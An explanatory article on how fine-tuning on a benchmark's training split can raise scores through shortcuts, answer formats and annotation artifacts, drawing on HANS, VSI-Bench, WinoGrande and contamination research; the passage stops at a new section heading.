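# Why fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training split can make its scores misleading

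## What does a benchmark score claim, and what does a training split change?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress on some capability, called the benchmark's target ability. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and its target ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its target ability is knowledge of the world.

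Many benchmarks have a test split, which is used for scoring, and a training split, which gives developers further items with answers to train on. The benchmark's makers usually produce all the items by the same process and then divide them at random between the two splits.

Developers pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts words well across a vast amount of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. If the examples come from a benchmark's training split, the benchmark's test measures in-distribution generalization, which *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019)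 defines as success on new examples from the same distribution as the training set. The main alternatives do not train the model on the split. A zero-shot test gives the model no examples of the task, in training or in the prompt, and a few-shot test puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training split usually raises the test score, often by a lot, but the higher score can mislead people about what the model can do. A model can score near the maximum on a test of commonsense reasoning while its commonsense reasoning hardly improves, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

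### What a held-out score guarantees

The statistical case for trusting a test split is sound but limited. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, presents it for a fixed model *f*. Let *P* be the distribution of questions *x* paired with correct answers *y*. The test split is used to estimate the population error, which is the probability that *f* answers wrongly on a new pair from *P*. This error can't be observed directly, but the share of wrong answers on *n* test items from *P* is an unbiased estimate of it, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/*n*).

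The precision of a benchmark score depends on the number of test items. To be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, a tester needs about 10,000 items, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not assume a large sample. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a margin of just under three points at worst.

Fine-tuning on the training split does not invalidate this estimate. A fine-tuned model that gets 90% of held-out items right will get about 90% of further items from the same source right. This holds for any fixed model, however its developers arrived at it, as long as the test items played no part in producing or choosing it. Developers can easily break this condition by using test results to build the next model, and the estimate then starts to become less reliable.

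The guarantee holds only for *P*, which covers everything about how the items came to be, including who wrote them, what instructions they followed, and how they tended to phrase things. A test of the same ability written by other people has a different *P*, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the layer that outputs the label. On held-out MNLI items, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the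 lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This was the most extreme result, and the copies behaved much more alike on most other categories of the second test. Still, someone choosing a copy by its MNLI score could not have known how well it would handle these swaps.

*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) distinguishes between learning a task and learning a dataset. A BERT model fine-tuned on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 86.5 on SQuAD but only 35.6 on TriviaQA, another set of questions to answer from a text. A BERT model trained on several datasets together, including TriviaQA, scored 72.5 on TriviaQA, so the questions were not simply too hard for BERT.

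### Two readings of one number

Whether fine-tuning on a benchmark's training split makes a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to show. In classical machine learning, the training split is part of the task, and everyone competes to learn the most from the same examples. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the rule as "Anything goes on the training set." The score rates a learning method, and the method's rank matters more than the exact score. According to the essay, rankings of image-recognition models carried over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their accuracy figures did not.

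Researchers still train on benchmark training data to compare methods. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compares designs for one component of a language model after giving every design the same further training, on a mixture that included GSM8K problems and MMLU's auxiliary training set. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), which concerns a reinforcement-learning method, trains on GSM8K's full training split and tests on its official test split. Such comparisons require only that the methods be treated equally, so they don't depend on whether the resulting model is good at mathematics.

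In capability testing, people read the score as a property of the model, such as an ability to reason about numbers or knowledge of college-level law. This is the reading that reaches the public. According to the Max Planck essay, chief executives now recite MMLU scores to shareholders. This is a much larger claim because it extends beyond *P* to uses nobody sampled from, and it needs its own evidence, which measurement theorists discuss under the name construct validity. Developers also no longer all start from the same training data. One may have used the split and another not, yet their scores appear in the same column.

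OpenAI mixed part of the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into GPT-4's training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) advises readers to treat the GSM8K result as something between a true few-shot score and full tuning to the benchmark. Readers cannot tell where in that range the result falls.

### Linzen's critique of the standard routine

The best-known criticism of this routine is Linzen (2020), *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, written when the routine dominated language research. The paper called it Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation. Under PAID, developers pretrain a model on as much text as they like, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training split, and test it on items from the same distribution.

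Linzen objected to both halves of the name. "Pretraining-agnostic" means that leaderboards ignored how much text each model had been trained on. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018, and a year later Google's T5 was trained on roughly 130 billion. T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, more than 20 points above BERT and just short of the human annotators' 89.8%. The two models had similar designs and training objectives, so Linzen attributed most of the jump to scale. Such a ranking mixes the effects of design, training text and computing budget.

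The complaint about identical distributions bears more directly on training splits. Datasets contain regularities that their makers never intended. In Linzen's example, workers are paid to write a sentence that contradicts a given one. A quick way to do this is to insert "not", so the word becomes a good predictor of the label "contradiction". Dividing the dataset at random spreads this pattern evenly over both splits. Neural networks have few built-in biases about which patterns to use, so they learn this one along with everything else that predicts the label, and the test split counts the resulting answers as correct. But the pattern doesn't hold in general, since "the man is awake" implies "the man is not sleeping". Researchers now call such a pattern a shortcut. On Linzen's account, training and testing on splits of the same dataset favours whichever architecture best learns that dataset's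 fine-grained statistics, whether or not they hold elsewhere.

Linzen proposed test-only benchmarks, writing that "we should not fine-tune our models on the evaluation benchmark". A model would still have to learn what the task is, but from a separate dataset.

The argument has two limits. First, Linzen's standard was human language learning, and he grants that models built by the PAID routine have considerable value in applications. The routine measures exactly what an engineer wants to know when future inputs will resemble the training examples. Second, the paper is dated. It discussed BERT and T5, and the 130 billion words that seemed huge in 2020 are few compared with the 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used in some training runs of Meta's Llama 4. Developers now prompt one general model to do many tasks, where they once fine-tuned a separate copy for each. But the point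 about random splits still applies, whatever the model, whenever someone trains on a split and then treats the test score as a measure of capability.

### Four kinds of training that people confuse

Accusations that a developer "trained on the benchmark" can refer to any of four things, and they do not deserve the same response.

| What the model trains on | Example for GSM8K | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
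| Test items | The 1,319 test problems | Malpractice if deliberate, contamination in any case |
| Near-equivalents of test items | A test problem with new names and wording but the same calculation | Malpractice if deliberate, contamination in any case |
| The official training split | The problems released for training | Accepted, if disclosed |
| The same kind of task | School maths problems from other collections | Accepted |

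Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close equivalents. There is no dispute that training on the test items themselves counts. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) calls fine-tuning on the test split "cheating". Test items can also enter training data by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in reinforcement-learning data for the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

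Near-equivalents of test items are harder to detect. Palavalli and colleagues count a paraphrased test item as contamination, since it still gives away the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items where learning to solve them is enough to solve a test item, and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Standard filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and all the methods combined removed only 0.57% of the MBPP pairs, so a developer can run the usual checks in good faith and still train on near-equivalents.

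Researchers disagree about whether training on a benchmark's training split counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues say that fine-tuning on it is "clearly not contamination". Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, count training sets in the pretraining data as benchmark leakage, which they say should be avoided. When they continued training Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, on the training sets of all the benchmarks in their study, its MMLU score rose from 43% to 52%. Adding the test prompts raised it to 56%, and adding the test items raised it to 96%. They object that such training turns a few-shot test into an in-distribution one. Palavalli and colleagues concede nearly the same point, that prior training on a task may break the assumption behind a zero-shot score. The two positions are therefore closer than their terms make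 them seem, and it is fine to use the split as long as the result isn't presented as zero-shot or few-shot.

The name of the last category comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024). Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task a model will be tested on, for instance by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or by choosing the pretraining mixture according to benchmark results. They insist that this is not malpractice, though it does distort comparisons between models. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers use a suite of benchmarks to guide their decisions and set four others aside to avoid overfitting to the suite. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes relatedness between tasks from leakage of individual items, and reports a check of about six million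 training examples for leakage.

Real datasets do not always keep these categories separate. MMLU's "auxiliary training set" consists of roughly 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, not from MMLU itself. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that these questions lean towards reading comprehension, while MMLU's test covers general knowledge. Training on them therefore belongs in the table's bottom row. *INTACT* (2026) found 32 test questions from ECQA, a commonsense benchmark, in ECQA's own training split, so even someone who fine-tuned on that split in good faith trained on test questions.

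Training practices that are judged to be worse conduct do not necessarily raise scores more. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, Palavalli and colleagues found that training on new items from the same source often helped as much as training on the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, using worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the half used for training and to 87% on the other half, so memorizing particular items can explain very little of the gain. On MBPP, the same method added 17 points on the items the model had seen and only 2 on the others, so the share that memorization can explain varies a good deal between benchmarks.

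*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final phase of pretraining to measure few-shot ability. Meta then tried adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta's explanation is that the large model already reasoned well enough not to need the extra data. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the small model's gain. A few thousand problems may have taught it mathematics it lacked, or it may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic and learned how GSM8K questions are usually structured and what form the answers take. Either would produce the same test score, so a fine-tuned score alone doesn't show what the fine-tuning added.

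## How can a model learn a benchmark without gaining the ability?

A model can gain points without gaining ability by learning shortcuts. A small calculation shows how much one shortcut can be worth. Suppose that every item in a benchmark offers two choices, so guessing gives 50%. In 60% of the items, one choice contains a cue, such as a particular word, and the choice with the cue is correct 90% of the time. A model that follows the cue where it appears and guesses elsewhere scores

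0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

This model scores 74% with none of the target ability. Held-out items from the same source contain the cue just as often, so it scores 74% on them too. On a test of the same ability written by other people, where the cue doesn't predict the answer, its score falls to 50%. If the cue points to the wrong choice in 90% of the items that contain it, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 26%.

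Another model could reach 74% by properly solving 48% of the items and guessing on the other 52%. It would score 74% on all three tests if they are equally hard, but its score on the original benchmark alone wouldn't distinguish it from the first model.

Most real models probably solve some items and use the cue on others. If a model solves a share *a* of the items and uses the cue on the rest, the cue adds 24 × (1 − *a*) points compared with guessing, assuming it is as common in the items the model can't solve as in the others. The cue adds 24 points for a model with no ability, 12 for one that solves half the items and 2.4 for one that solves 90%. Shortcuts can therefore raise weak models' scores the most, which could be one reason GSM8K's training set helped Meta's small Llama 3 model so much more than its largest.

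### Wording left by annotators

The best-known shortcuts come from the habits of the people who write the items. To build SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI with about 570,000 sentence pairs, its makers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence mentions "at least three people", the possible one adds that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one says she is not taking money for them.

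Each sentence follows a habit that recurs throughout the dataset. Workers wrote true sentences by being vaguer than the caption, possibly true ones by adding a motive or a detail, and false ones by adding a negation, as in Linzen's example. The word "cat" also became a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many photos showed dogs. The makers' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample answers turned dogs into "animals" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

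Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits could help a model by training a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. The classifier looked only at words and pairs of adjacent words. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored about 53%, against 35%. A model like this, which sees too little of each item to solve it properly, is called a partial-input baseline, and a score above chance reveals shortcuts. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing on ten datasets of this kind in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and their one-sentence model did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them.

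Replacing the workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only one sentence of each pair also do well when language models wrote the pairs. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because wrong answers can differ in style from right ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to pick the correct answer without seeing the question. They trained it on the benchmark's training split if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test items.

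Given only the answer choices, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices per question, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's choices alone, so training added 18 of the 31 points above chance, which a tester who only prompted the original model would have missed.

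### Skewed answers and templates

A benchmark can contain shortcuts even when no one writes its questions individually. Most questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from videos of indoor scenes, are fixed templates with object names inserted. One template asks how many objects of a given kind are in the room, and more than half of the correct answers are "2". According to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, a model that always answers "2" scores 62% on these questions. VSI-Bench leaves out objects that appear only once, to avoid trivial questions, and this exclusion presumably helped make "2" so common.

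*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar skew in CV-Bench, which tests image understanding. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model fine-tuned on a training split from the same generator would learn both patterns, and could then answer many of these questions without perceiving depth.

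### The answer format

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to format its answers. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2-7B, on CV-Bench questions without the images and tested it on other CV-Bench questions, also without images. Its score rose by 13.1 points. Before training, many of its answers began with a word where the test expected the letter of an option. The researchers gave these answers the credit a random guess would earn. If they had marked them wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, and the extra 5.3 points would have come from learning to reply with a letter.

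Unlike the other shortcuts, learning the answer format can raise a model's score even when the benchmark's answers have no flaws. A model may have the target ability and lose points only because it hasn't learned the form of answer the test requires. Fine-tuning then corrects a score that was too low, without improving the ability. Models also differ in how familiar they already are with a format, which distorts comparisons between them.

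### Facts the test reuses

VSI-Bench also includes questions about the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The dishwashers in its videos average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned to answer "about 90" for dishwashers doesn't need the video. The same shortcut works for beds and washing machines, but not for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

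Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on part of the test set and scored it on the rest. It received only the object's category and some statistics about that category, not the videos. It scored 61.4% on the size questions under a rule that gives partial credit for near misses, while a baseline that relies on the most frequent answers scored 29.9%. Almost all of the random forest's predictive power came from the category's average size.

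Such a model learns a short list of typical sizes. The list is accurate and could be useful outside the benchmark, but VSI-Bench is supposed to test whether a model can judge size from what it sees.

A model may also know such facts from pretraining. Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which a model has before fine-tuning, from statistical ones, which it can learn from patterns in the benchmark. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MMMU questions without images, its score hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the split adds little when the shortcut is general knowledge the model already has.

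### HANS and shortcuts that use the whole item

A partial-input baseline can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the parts of an item. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the test on which the 100 copies of BERT differed so widely, to catch three such shortcuts in models trained on MNLI. The broadest is to predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The second covers only unbroken runs of words, so a model using it wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies that the actor danced. The third covers only complete grammatical units, so a model using it wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept.

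For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84% on held-out items. On HANS, its accuracy was at least 95% where a shortcut gave the right answer, but 16%, 4% and 16% where the three shortcuts gave the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. This is close to the toy case in which the cue indicates the wrong answer. Paid online workers got only 76% of HANS items right, but they did equally well on both kinds of item, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

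MNLI's training split has few examples that would discourage BERT from relying on the word-overlap shortcut. Of its 392,702 pairs, 2,158 support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can label those 133 correctly by learning another shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS. So BERT had been capable of giving the right answers all along. But the added pairs were very like a training split for HANS, and they had the same weakness. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled several of them well and failed completely on others. In one case, it had seen many examples in which a passive sentence did not imply the second sentence, and it failed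 on every example in which a passive sentence did imply it.

### Why training favours the easy pattern

Developers fine-tune a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training answers. For one item, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. After each batch of items, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. This procedure, called gradient descent, strengthens whatever lowers the loss, whether that is the target ability or a shortcut.

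In the toy case, a model that guesses has an average loss of 1 bit per item. If it learns to give 90% probability to the choice with the cue, its average loss falls to about 0.68 bits. To do this, it may only have to link one feature it can already detect to the answer. The real ability could bring the loss to zero, but it may require many changes that help only in combination, so the first small steps towards it reduce the loss very little.

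Once a model uses the cue, it also gets less training signal to learn anything else. On a two-choice item, the signal towards the right answer is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model already gives that answer. The gap is 0.5 for a model that guesses. Using the cue shrinks it to 0.1 on the 54% of benchmark items where the cue is right. Training continues because the gap is still 0.5 on items without the cue and rises to 0.9 on the few where the cue is wrong. The model can close these gaps by acquiring the ability, but it can also memorize the exceptions or find a second shortcut, such as the negation pattern in MNLI.

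Whether a network relies on a pattern depends on how easy the pattern is to extract as well as how well it predicts the answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated artificial data with two features and varied each one's reliability and ease of extraction separately. When one feature was much easier to extract, networks could prefer it even though it was less reliable. In images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour predicted the label, an image-recognition network likewise favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result, in which networks relied only on the simplest feature when every feature predicted the label perfectly.

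The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For *N* examples, its length is

(bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (extra bits per example).

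A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than the real ability but needs more corrections. Suppose that in the toy case the real ability takes 6,800 more bits to describe than the cue but needs 0.68 fewer bits of corrections per example. The cue then gives the shorter total until *N* reaches 6,800 / 0.68 = 10,000 examples, after which the real ability does.

Marty and colleagues tested this account on handwritten digits, where a network had to say whether a digit was above or below 5 and could use either the digit's shape or its colour. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

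A bigger training split may not solve the problem, as another of their experiments suggests. Here the images also contained small watermarks, which were harder to learn than the digits' shapes but predicted the label better. As the researchers added data, the networks shifted from using the shapes to using the watermarks. More examples from the same source can thus stop a model from relying on a simple shortcut but lead it to learn a more complex one.

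These were mostly small networks learning artificial tasks from scratch. A large pretrained model may already have the target ability, so using it may be as easy as using a shortcut. Marty and colleagues also argue that pretraining makes the better solution easier to learn. But pretraining doesn't guarantee that the model will use what it knows. Earlier research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, yet after training on MNLI it still got 0% on the HANS items that swap them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI had not taught BERT how this knowledge applies to the task.

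### The VSI-Bench experiment

Brown and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much a modern model can gain this way. They used VSI-Bench, a benchmark of 5,130 questions whose design implies that a model needs vision to answer them. The researchers made a training set for it, VSI-Train-10k, by applying the benchmark's own method to different scenes. They took rooms from the training portions of the three collections of 3D scans behind VSI-Bench, extracted object counts, positions and room sizes, and put these into the benchmark's templates. The templates covered seven question types, leaving out only route planning. The researchers then sampled 10,000 questions at random, with at most 20 of each type per scene. The result is what this kind of benchmark would normally offer as an official training split, and it contains none of the test questions.

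They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that takes video and text, on these questions. They scored it on VSI-Bench before and after, both with and without the video.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score with video by 20.4 points, which a developer could easily report as a large advance in spatial reasoning. But it also raised the score without video by 18.8 points, or 92% as much. The fine-tuned model did better without the video than the original model had done with it. Seeing the video helped the fine-tuned model only 1.6 points more than it had helped the original.

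This shows that a model can gain almost as much as reported without any visual input. The 20.4-point gain therefore isn't evidence of better spatial reasoning unless someone rules out that the model learned to answer without using what it was shown.

A model that improves without the video may still use the video when it has it. For example, fine-tuning might teach it to count chairs correctly by watching, and also that the answer is usually "2". It would then count the chairs when it had the video and answer "2" when it didn't. Both scores would rise on the same questions, so subtracting the gain without video from the gain with video would wrongly suggest that the model had learned almost nothing visual.

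### Did the model use the shortcut when it could see?

Researchers had the same argument about sentence pairs. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 70% when it saw only the second sentence of each pair and 91% when it saw both. To find out how the two-sentence model reached its answers, they took items solvable with a shortcut and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct label. In one pair, the second sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert, and they changed the setting in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara.

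The second sentence stayed the same, so a model that used only that sentence would now be wrong. On SNLI, the two-sentence model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from "might be true" to "must be true". So it usually used the first sentence, but not reliably. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this work to more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on such shortcuts varies with both. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 language models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose reliance on the answer choices alone. They found no sign of such reliance when the models were also given the question.

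These results are a good reason not to equate a high partial-input score with cheating. The models may still rely on shortcuts, though, because HANS shows that a model can use both sentences and still compare them badly.

For spatial reasoning from video, the evidence is mixed. *ReVSI* reports that models fine-tuned on spatial data improve much less on its rebuilt questions than on VSI-Bench. This difference could have several causes, because *ReVSI* also corrected wrong answers and changed the question types. In a more direct test, it removed every frame that showed the object in a counting question, so that the right answer became zero. The fine-tuned models often still reported seeing the object. Some general-purpose models also kept high scores after the relevant evidence was removed, so fine-tuning is not the only cause.

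*Cambrian-S* (2025), however, presents models trained on a large set of spatial questions. Their scores dropped by about 8% on a version of VSI-Bench from which Brown and colleagues had removed many of the most guessable questions, but they still beat the proprietary models in the comparison. That would be hard to explain if they had learned only to guess. Most likely, fine-tuning on VSI-Bench's kind of question teaches some real spatial skill along with a good deal of guesswork, and the ordinary score does not show how much of each.

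The proportions also vary between benchmarks. *RSVideo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about remote-sensing videos, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own training set with the videos included, then tested the model with and without video. It scored 36.6% with video and 23.5% with text alone, where guessing gives 20%. The model had learned only a weak way to answer without the video, so training on a benchmark's own kind of question does not always produce the near-equal gains seen on VSI-Bench.

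## What did Winograd schemas show once the training set was taken away?

The VSI-Bench experiment tested a fine-tuned model without the video. Researchers can also test a model before it is fine-tuned. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Back to Square One* with Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which fine-tuned models had come close to human scores. They concluded that the models performed at random without the training set. That conclusion seems too simple, because their results depended heavily on how they scored the models that had not been fine-tuned.

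### The trophy and the suitcase

In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" means. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in a 1972 thesis. The two sentences are called twins, and the word that differs is called the special word.

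In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with these schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) presented them as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The answers had to be obvious to people but hard to find from word associations. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Cruder tricks fail because the schemas come in twins. For example, always choosing the noun mentioned last gets exactly one twin of each pair right, no better than guessing.

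The usual version of the challenge has 273 sentences and no training split. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that this was deliberate. The team, which includes two of the challenge's creators, saw "no point in training an AI program to solve Winograd schemas specifically". The challenge was meant for programs that could supposedly already work out what pronouns refer to in any text. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem and leave language understanding unsolved.

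At first nobody found the tricks. The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, and the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. Three years later a fine-tuned model scored 90% on the 273 sentences.

### WinoGrande and its 41,000 training items

That model came from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*. They suspected that language models did well on Winograd schemas by exploiting accidental patterns, and wanted a larger and harder test. Paid online workers wrote 77,000 sentences in twin pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun, and other workers checked them. The researchers then filtered out items whose answers simple classifiers could predict from a language model's internal representation of the text. People still got 94% of the remaining items right.

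All 1,267 development items and 1,767 test items in WinoGrande passed this filter, but only 9,248 of the 40,938 items in the full training split did. The filter rejected the rest as too predictable, and the researchers released them as extra training material.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the full training split, scored 79.1% on WinoGrande's test set and 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. Its WinoGrande score rose from about 59% with 800 training items to 79% with 41,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the model would need more than 118,000 items to match people.

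However, Sakaguchi and colleagues report in a footnote that RoBERTa did no better than chance when they trained it on only the 9,248 items that had passed the filter. When they trained it on 10,234 items from the full training split, it scored 74.7%. So RoBERTa's success depended on training on the predictable items. It may have learned patterns from them that remained in the test despite the filter. Or a model may need some easy examples before it can learn anything from hard ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues advised taking the high scores on older tests "with a grain of salt", since they might reflect flaws in those tests.

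### What a training split can teach

Elazar and colleagues started from the premise that common sense includes too many facts (steel is hard, planets are big) for any training split of practical size to cover. A model must therefore get most of this knowledge elsewhere, for instance from pretraining, and the split should teach it only the format of the task.

They illustrated the problem with a WinoGrande training item about someone who buys a steel property and a wooden one, in which the steel one is harder. A model might learn from this item that steel is hard, and could then solve a schema from the original challenge in which a large ball crashes through a table because the ball is made of steel. But it wouldn't learn anything about styrofoam from the item. If a model's score comes from thousands of facts learned this way, it reflects what the split happened to cover more than the model's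 common sense.

This is convincing about facts, but applying them is a different matter. A model might know that steel is hard and still need practice before it can use that fact to fill in a blank. Such practice would teach it more than the format, though no new facts about the world.

### Scoring twins together

The researchers first changed the scoring. Ordinary accuracy gives credit for each sentence separately. Under group scoring, a pair earns a point only if the model gets both sentences right, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. More generally, a group of near-identical items receives the score of its worst item.

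The two scores together reveal more than either does alone. Let *s* be the share of single sentences right, *g* the share of pairs fully right and *h* the share of pairs half right. A half-right pair contributes one correct sentence out of two, so

*s* = *g* + *h*/2.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on the development items. The filter had often removed one twin and left the other, so only 568 of the 1,267 sentences still had a twin. On these, RoBERTa's single score was 71.49% and its group score 58.45%. It therefore got exactly one twin right in *h* = 2 × (71.49 − 58.45) = 26.08% of the pairs and both wrong in about 15%. Its single score on all 1,267 sentences was 78.3%, which implies about 84% on the sentences without a twin. They suspect that those sentences are easier and contain more shortcuts.

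RoBERTa's score falls from 71% to 58% under group scoring, which counts a pair only if the model gets both twins right, but the score for guessing falls further, from 50% to 25%. A model that solved 43% of the pairs and guessed on the others would get almost the same scores as RoBERTa: 43 + 57 × 0.5 = 71.5% for single sentences and 43 + 57 × 0.25 = 57.25% for pairs. Group scoring therefore gives no particular reason to suspect the fine-tuned model of using tricks that work for only one twin.

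On the original challenge, the same model's single score was 89.71% and its group score was 79.41%. These scores correspond to 108 pairs fully right, 28 half right and none fully wrong, so every error came from choosing the same noun for both twins.

### Sentences that make no sense

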